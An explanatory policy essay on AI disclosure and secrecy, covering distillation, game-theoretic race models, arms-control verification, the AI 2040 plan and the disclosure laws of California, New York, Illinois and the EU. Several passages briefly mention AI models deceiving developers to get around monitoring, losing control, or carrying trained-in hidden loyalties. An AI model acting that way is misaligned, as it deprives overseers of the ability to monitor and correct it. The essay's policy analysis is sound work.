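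Secrecy can hinder innovation too. During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all the remaining orders in November 1945, so an order on a 1940 application could last for years, while one on a 1945 application ended within months. Gross (2022) used this difference in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study how secrecy affected later research, comparing secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and field.

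Among inventors who did not work for the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap was largest among inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which Gross describes as a missing generation of follow-on work. Companies that received many secrecy orders also shifted their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. Small companies without a government customer reacted most strongly. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 or 1946, compared with about 10% of terms from ordinary patents.

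The orders did keep the technology hidden. New words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only after the government lifted the orders. So by keeping an invention hidden, secrecy can both protect it and slow other people's research.

Gross found no such loss of citations for companies that had contracts with the wartime research office. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted people, especially military suppliers. That may explain the difference, although Gross did not test it directly. If it does, controlled sharing can preserve some of the benefit of openness, which is encouraging for tiered disclosure.

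The three policies differ in what they did to the inventor, and this affects how well each fits AI.

| Policy | What the government changed | What the company could still do | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting | Rivals saw profits and business plans | Keep its technical methods secret | Publishing a model's cost, compute or internal use |
| Earlier patent publication | Rivals saw a technical description sooner | Exclude others once it had the patent | Publishing a training method, but with a monopoly attached |
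| Wartime secrecy | Nobody else could see the invention | Offer it to the government, but not patent it or freely sell it | Classified AI research |

Gross's case is therefore an imperfect measure of the harm done by ordinary corporate secrecy. A company under a secrecy order could not publish its invention, and it also lost its patent rights and often its customers, whereas an AI company that hides its methods can still sell the model.

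### Copying through the product

AI companies can already learn from each other without disclosure through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer writes many questions, sends them to the teacher through an ordinary app or API, removes the bad answers, and trains the student to produce answers like the rest. The student does not get the teacher's weights and will usually be weaker overall, but it can acquire useful skills at a fraction of the original cost. Companies also legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

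The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for a busy customer. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee the same month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused and have an interest in restrictions on them, so their accusations are weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be. But distillation is well known and clearly works.

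Distillation is also one reason companies hide their models' full reasoning. A student model learns very little from the final answer to a mathematics problem, which may be a single number, but the pages of working show it which approach to try, how to check a step and when to start again. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding the rest. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully prevent distillation, because a customer can still ask the model to explain its answer step by step. It also leaves outside researchers with less evidence of how the model reached a conclusion.

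A law that required companies to publish all of this text would make copying easier, and developers would have good reason to object. California's law and the EU's code don't require that. A list of risk assessments or a summary of data sources contains no answers on which to train a student model. An evaluator could also read the full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement without giving competitors a copy.

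Distillation has not stopped developers from investing more. The cost of the largest training runs has kept growing rapidly, even though the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Developers evidently expect a short lead to earn enough to justify very large investments. An even shorter lead could still discourage them, as in the example above, where the inventor was happy with eight months but gave up at four. But publishing a safety framework gives rivals much less than the product itself does, so it seems unlikely to be what stops a company from investing.

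### When a slowdown is the aim

Some people want AI developers to slow down so that safety research, laws and other institutions have time to catch up. They would see a rule that delayed each new frontier model by a month as useful, whereas this section has so far treated slower progress as a drawback.

Bostrom attributes part of this disagreement to whose interests people count. He notes that almost 1% of the population dies each year. If very advanced AI would greatly extend lives, each month of delay means that a little under 0.1% of people now alive miss the benefit. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation therefore has a strong reason to hurry, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations may accept a long delay to slightly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

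Mandatory openness might not produce the slowdown that some people want. Requiring companies to publish their training methods might discourage the leader, but it would also help every follower, including careless ones. Bostrom adds that safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general increase in openness might speed up other AI research more than theirs. And if companies assign their safety researchers to write the required reports, safety work could slow down before other work does.

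## What happens when rivals can see each other's progress?

A company's report can change how rivals behave even if it contains no training method or anything else worth copying, because they can learn from it how far ahead or behind they are. A company that learns it has a narrow lead may cut its safety testing to stay ahead. One that learns it is far behind may give up, or take bigger risks to catch up. Two companies that would both like to slow down can do so more easily if each can see what the other is doing.

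### A race in which safety costs speed

An early model of this problem produced an awkward result for supporters of disclosure. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

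score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30% chance of disaster.

When µ is high, the teams are further apart in capability, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

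Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this under three conditions:

- no information, where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own;
- private information, where each team knows only its own capability;
- public information, where every team knows every capability.

Suppose two teams are competing, with µ = 2 and e = 1. With no information, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 5 points. The team gains nothing overall, so both teams stay completely safe.

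When each team knows only its own capability, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. In equilibrium each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. When teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. The weaker team would drop every precaution if that let it win, and the leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

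The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but no disclosure rule could make developers ignorant of their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to that ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

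Publication raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third. With five teams, it makes almost no difference. In these examples, enmity matters more than secrecy. In the first row, keeping capabilities private reduces the risk from 42% to 33%, but halving enmity reduces it to 23% even when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries or merging projects to reduce enmity, and acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

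### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They write about states, but the same reasoning applies to companies. For two rivals,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between their scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so luck decides almost everything. If m is 6, the same lead gives 65%, and if m is 50 it gives more than 99%. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which m is infinite.

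Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at m = 6. When capabilities are published, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut corners. When a small lead is worth little, even close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, and those who can see each other's capabilities quickly restore their precautions.

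Every version of the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but several AI companies now run powerful models internally, and any of them could have an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when either side can cause a disaster, each takes fewer precautions because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

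They illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: after Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months | Nuclear non-proliferation: countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see they were far behind and did not race |
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race | Long-range missiles: the United States feared it was behind and built more than 1,000 by 1965 |

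The missile case is the most relevant to disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A boast that nobody could check had encouraged a build-up that accurate, checked information might have largely prevented. These cases are only illustrations, though, and South Africa's rivals had other reasons not to respond.

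A small lead doesn't seem very decisive in the ordinary AI market. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and the best open-weight models are not far behind. But some people expect that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from everyone else. If companies believe this, they will act as if m is very high, whether or not they are right.

The models also assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. This is a reason to doubt that a distant second will give up once it sees the gap, although a game among volunteers is weak evidence about companies with boards and regulators.

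### When a warning doubles as an advertisement

A company may reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need for patches and also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

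Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone. The warning contains no technical instructions, but a rival that reads it raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects. The rival may then speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. A voluntary reporting scheme would therefore tend to miss their warnings.

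Paying laboratories to report helps only partly. Over a wide range of conditions in the model, a 20% larger reward produces 20% more warnings, but it also makes the rival 20% more likely to speed up after each one. The rival therefore speeds up 44% more often (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Someone who checked only the number and accuracy of the warnings would miss this. Adding a confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning, which supports sending the most revealing reports to a regulator.

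In the model, a laboratory whose only reward for warning is a lower risk of accident will publish only when it expects the defensive benefit to outweigh the harm from a faster rival. Its voluntary warnings therefore reduce the total risk, even if some of them speed up a competitor, so the model doesn't imply that laboratories should keep quiet. Ding shows that warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk once someone pays for them.

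It is harder to tell how often this happens in practice. OpenAI expanded its restricted-access programme for cybersecurity models soon after the Mythos announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence of a reaction is clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI has said it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Since rumours were enough to prompt that effort, companies can't count on withholding a safety report to stop rivals learning of their progress.

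### Slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In the paper's model, two companies advance until they choose to stop for good, and each step forward risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Beyond a certain point, each company wants to stop if the other does.

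If the companies can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, the first to stop falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, so both may race until there is a disaster.

However, faster news about a rival does not always help. If each company also fears that its rival is reckless and will never stop, it is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. In one numerical example, a company sees only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. One unit of time in the example is the average wait for a disaster if the race continues.

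| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What two willing companies do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | May stop together, or may race |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Race, because each waits for the other |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Very probably stop |

The exact numbers mean little outside the example, but they suggest that a small increase in transparency could make things worse before a larger one makes them better.

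*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies slow down and speed up again, a less extreme choice than stopping for good. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies can choose to move no faster than it does. Each keeps to this pace because it expects that cheating would make its rival start racing. But a company can cheat in secret for as long as its new models stay internal. If the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react.

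Transparency about internal models matters most when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is very low, companies race even when they can see all of their rivals' progress. If it is high enough, they can sustain a slower pace however long models stay hidden. At moderate risk, they can sustain it only if models stay hidden briefly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten that time by tracking internal progress. An evaluator that reported only whether a company was keeping to the slower pace would also give rivals much less to copy than a published score would.

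Companies that want to slow down together may face legal challenges under competition law. In September 2026 Amodei called publicly for pacing AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, but it generally allows each to reach the same decision independently.

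Companies could pace themselves as Fudenberg and Koh describe without any agreement, since each only watches the other and responds. However, cartels also rely on seeing quickly when a member cheats, so competition authorities may distrust a system that shows AI companies one another's plans. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts asked about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until a court or regulator clarifies the limits, companies will find it safer to report to a government than to one another.

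### Why states rarely accept inspectors

Governments can legally agree to slow down, but they have to worry about security as well as market share. Countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. The paper points out that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

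In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another monitors it. The first state complies if

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deal is worth 50 to the first state. A secret programme would cost 2 and have a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 200 before the next inspection. The expected gain is 20, or 18 after the cost. A finished weapon soon becomes public knowledge, so what matters is the chance, d, that inspectors detect an unfinished programme:

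(0.1 + 0.9 × d) × 50 ≥ 18.

This holds if d is at least 29%. If the weapon were worth 400, d would have to be at least 73%. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, but they have to be better when cheating would bring a bigger advantage.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But the inspected buildings often hold other secrets too.

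Suppose inspection ranges from 0 (none) to 10 (complete access). If inspectors can reliably catch cheating only at level 6 or above, and the inspected state can tolerate no more than level 4, no deal is possible, however much goodwill the two sides have. A new tool that catches cheating at level 3 would let both sides accept level 3 or 4. Hiding unrelated secrets from inspectors could also make a deal possible, by raising the level the inspected state can tolerate from 4 to 6.

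Coe and Vaynman compare this reasoning with negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspectors? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, shipyards were hard to hide | Not needed | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | Yes, including Britain's depleted stocks | No deal |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes, including Saddam Hussein's security arrangements | No deal, then war |
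| Long-range nuclear missiles (SALT I) | Yes, once satellites improved | Not needed | Treaty |
| Medium-range missiles (INF), 1980–83 | No | Yes, under "anytime anywhere" inspections | No deal |
| Medium-range missiles (INF), 1985–87 | No | Much less, with new procedures | Treaty |

Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid weapons and guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons. Governments could make the same mistake about AI if they assume that a laboratory refusing inspection is breaking the rules.

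The missile talks of the 1980s had a better outcome. Negotiators replaced inspections of almost any site with access to a single production facility. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with records in which officials worry about this trade-off. However, they chose the cases, and politics also changed between the two rounds of missile talks. Their claim that full inspections would have prevented the Iraq War is the hardest to accept, because a government that wanted to remove Saddam might have found another reason.

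They also expect deals to be easier between open societies, or when both sides trust a third party to inspect them and report only whether each is complying. That trust is fragile. For example, the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

### Can AI training be monitored in the same way?

A frontier training run is easier to see than a small weapons laboratory because it needs a large building, thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every run above a certain amount of compute in advance and allow monitoring. But the same data centre may handle commercial work, intelligence analysis and military projects. A monitor who checks chip numbers, network traffic and workloads could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and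 where the bottlenecks are.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles. Daley considers it still conjecture whether anyone can do this for AI chips against a determined government.

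Better technology may not make a deal possible either. AI tools can find a hidden training run in less data, but they can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. On the scale above, a new tool might lower the exposure needed to catch cheating from level 6 to level 4, but also lower the exposure that the inspected state can tolerate from level 4 to level 3. There would still be no deal, even though monitoring had improved a lot. If the inspected state then restricts access, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying.

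Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on a calculation of how many inspections it would take to tell explosions from earthquakes. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

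The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, since both sides could already destroy each other, but a state that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from a permitted run. And monitors have to catch a banned run during training, because once someone has copied the finished model, it is too late. Daley sees early warning as a more realistic aim than a limit on capabilities, but only when both sides value the warning more than the chance to surprise each other.

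### The four regimes in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, proposes a deal between the United States and China that would not require either side to trust the other. A supplement on transparency compares four ways to run AI research under such a deal. All four would protect model weights from foreign governments and keep leading models available to the public.

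| Regime | Who sees the research | Rough share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors at secure sites, who release edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | No estimate |

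The planners call the percentages very rough and say they are not security experts. Under filtered transparency, a lot of progress leaks because researchers still know the ideas when they leave work. Some progress would stay secret even under total transparency, because it consists of better datasets, many of which would be kept internal.

The planners prefer total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but they would do their research in monitored ones, separate from those that serve customers. One database, which no human could read directly, would hold the model weights and the most sensitive data. Another would hold code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. The public could also buy computing time and run experiments on unfinished models.

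A limit of about 1 megabyte a second on all outgoing information would protect the weights. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes, they would need

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days, to leave. A thief who could disguise them in only 1% of the traffic would need more than six years. A 100-kilobyte description of a new training method, by contrast, would leave in a tenth of a second. The limit therefore protects weights quite well and hardly protects ideas at all, which is what the planners intend.

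The planners favor publication mainly because it should lead to better decisions. Officials regulating secret research would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate, who have a conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could challenge a weak safety argument, and courts could check whether a regulator was being fair. More people could also do safety research on the latest models. The planners also think publication would make it harder to abuse power, because a company or government that trained hidden loyalties into a model would leave a record.

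They also argue that sharing algorithms removes much of the motive to race. Suppose a company could make its models more capable by letting them reason in a form that humans can't read. Today it might do so for fear that a competitor will do it first. Under total transparency, it would see any competitor trying this and would have to share whatever it gained. Under filtered transparency, the advantage would stay private, so the company would again be tempted.

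The planners admit several drawbacks. A secret project elsewhere could use the published algorithms. Companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. The planners accept the first risk because they consider bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects, and because they think it is extremely difficult to keep algorithms from the most capable spies. They would rather slow the discovery of new algorithms than try to keep them secret.

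### Would sharing algorithms end the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Sharing algorithms would shrink the lead, which makes the race more dangerous, but it would also lower enmity by making losing less painful. If the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity fell from 1 to 0.25, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. If enmity fell only to 0.5, the safety level would drop to 0.2. So sharing algorithms makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

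Total transparency may not reduce the pressure to race. Companies with identical algorithms would still compete for chips, data and customers, and governments would still want military advantages. Bostrom's concern that openness shrinks the leader's lead, and so leaves it less time to pause, also applies. The plan addresses these problems mostly by directly limiting how fast companies may advance, and transparency helps enforce those limits. Without the limits, total transparency could leave several companies equally capable and still under strong pressure to hurry.

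A cheating state could also use everyone else's published methods while revealing none of its own. *AI 2040* relies on the public to spot suspicious activity in the records, but a secret data centre would produce no public records, so the other side would have to find it through satellite images, power use or chip purchases. Fudenberg and Koh cite the plan among proposals that would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, but that threat is useful only against a site that someone has found.

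Total transparency is close to level 10 on the inspection scale, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, governments would accept it only if they first moved their military and intelligence work out of the monitored research centres. They would then need a way to show that nobody was training a frontier model at the places they had moved it to.

The leader may also see no reason to join. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a more conditional bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. A leader that shares discoveries in stages can stop if the laggard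 breaks its promise, but it can't take back an algorithm it has already published.

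## How do the laws decide what is published and what is withheld?

A government can pass a law to get information from companies on its own territory, whereas it would have to bargain with a rival state. It still has to decide who sees what. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do this by specifying which documents a developer publishes and which it gives to officials in confidence. The laws differ in how much officials see and in what happens when a developer withholds too much.

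### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its full duties apply to companies that have such a model and earn more than $500 million a year, including their affiliates' revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, sets out these duties.

These companies must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of internal use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The companies must follow their frameworks, review them every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. By the day they deploy a new model,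 they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

Deployment here means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This covers more than general release. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense when it gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, so SB 53 would have required a report if the model was above the threshold.

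The company sends its risk summaries and incident reports only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing, it must summarise any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's copies are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about incidents.

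SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the law would not require the developer to tell the state. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

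A company that breaks these rules, or its own framework, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises to test every model for 200 hours breaks the law if it stops at 150, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate testing". SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague promise is hard to call false, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

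### What a company may black out

A developer may cut a passage from a published document if the cut is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, and keep the original for five years. New York and Illinois use the same rule in nearly the same words.

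Suppose a company cuts two pages about how it monitors its internal AI agents and replaces them with "Details of monitoring removed to protect cybersecurity." Readers then know that the pages exist, what they concern and the company's reason for cutting them. This is better than an unmarked gap, but the company has to describe the cut only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If it believes that even the word "monitoring" would help an attacker, it can say less.

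None of the three states provides a procedure for contesting a redaction. A journalist who suspects that the two pages hide a bad test result can't ask an official to read the original, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The attorney general could argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the company had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. To make that case, the state would need the original. SB 53 only requires the company to keep it, so the attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. The federal Freedom of Information Act, which covers documents held by US agencies, is a better model because a requester can sue over a redaction and a judge can read the missing passage in private.

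The word "summary" may matter more than the redaction rule, though. A company that publishes a two-page summary of a 200-page risk assessment leaves out nearly everything without redacting a line. It then has no redactions to describe or justify, and the five-year rule doesn't apply. A company that wants to avoid attention will prefer a short summary to a long, visibly redacted one.

### New York and Illinois

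New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version is less strict than the original. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Most of the remaining differences from California give the state more information, or get it there sooner:

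- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- Its framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.
- If it wants to report on internal use on a different schedule, the state has to agree.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for, can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements.

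The office's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important of these, because it lets New York require more as the technology changes without passing another law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. However, New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, while California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its act as going a significant step further than the other two because developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed a similar measure, but it was left out of the final law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety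 Law* (2026), the Illinois act requires developers to register with the state and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, while the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, along with any other material the audit reasonably needs. The developer may insist that the auditor read this material on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for the report itself are still entitled only to a redacted version, so a private auditor can read passages that the state's emergency agency and attorney general may never see.

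Still, the auditor has to judge compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule. An auditor who concludes that a company cited cybersecurity to redact a result that was merely embarrassing could list that as a material deviation. The company might try to redact this finding too, but it would have to describe and justify that redaction. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to letting an outsider challenge a redaction.

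Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as looking like an intentionally coordinated set. For disclosure, the last two descriptions fit the texts better. A company that writes one framework in the detail New York requires, reports every incident within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit will meet most of the requirements in all three states. It will still have to file with three sets of officials and register in two states.

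### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whatever its revenue. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, and a company with a model above it can argue that the model doesn't.

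Every provider must publish the summary of training content described earlier. It must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask for at any time. Businesses that build on the model must receive enough information from the provider to understand its abilities and limits. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

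The Act requires companies to publish little about severe risks, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories give the office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and they may not redact either unless national security law requires it. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

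In the EU, the regulator reads the full document and the public may see very little of it, while California officials read the same redacted framework as everyone else. The EU code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody gets hurt.

The Act requires the Commission and national authorities to request only the information they strictly need, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, and to secure what they hold against intruders. An office with unredacted safety reports from several leading developers is an obvious target for spies, and a single break-in could expose all of the reports. California avoids this danger by collecting much less information, but that leaves the state much less informed.

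The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

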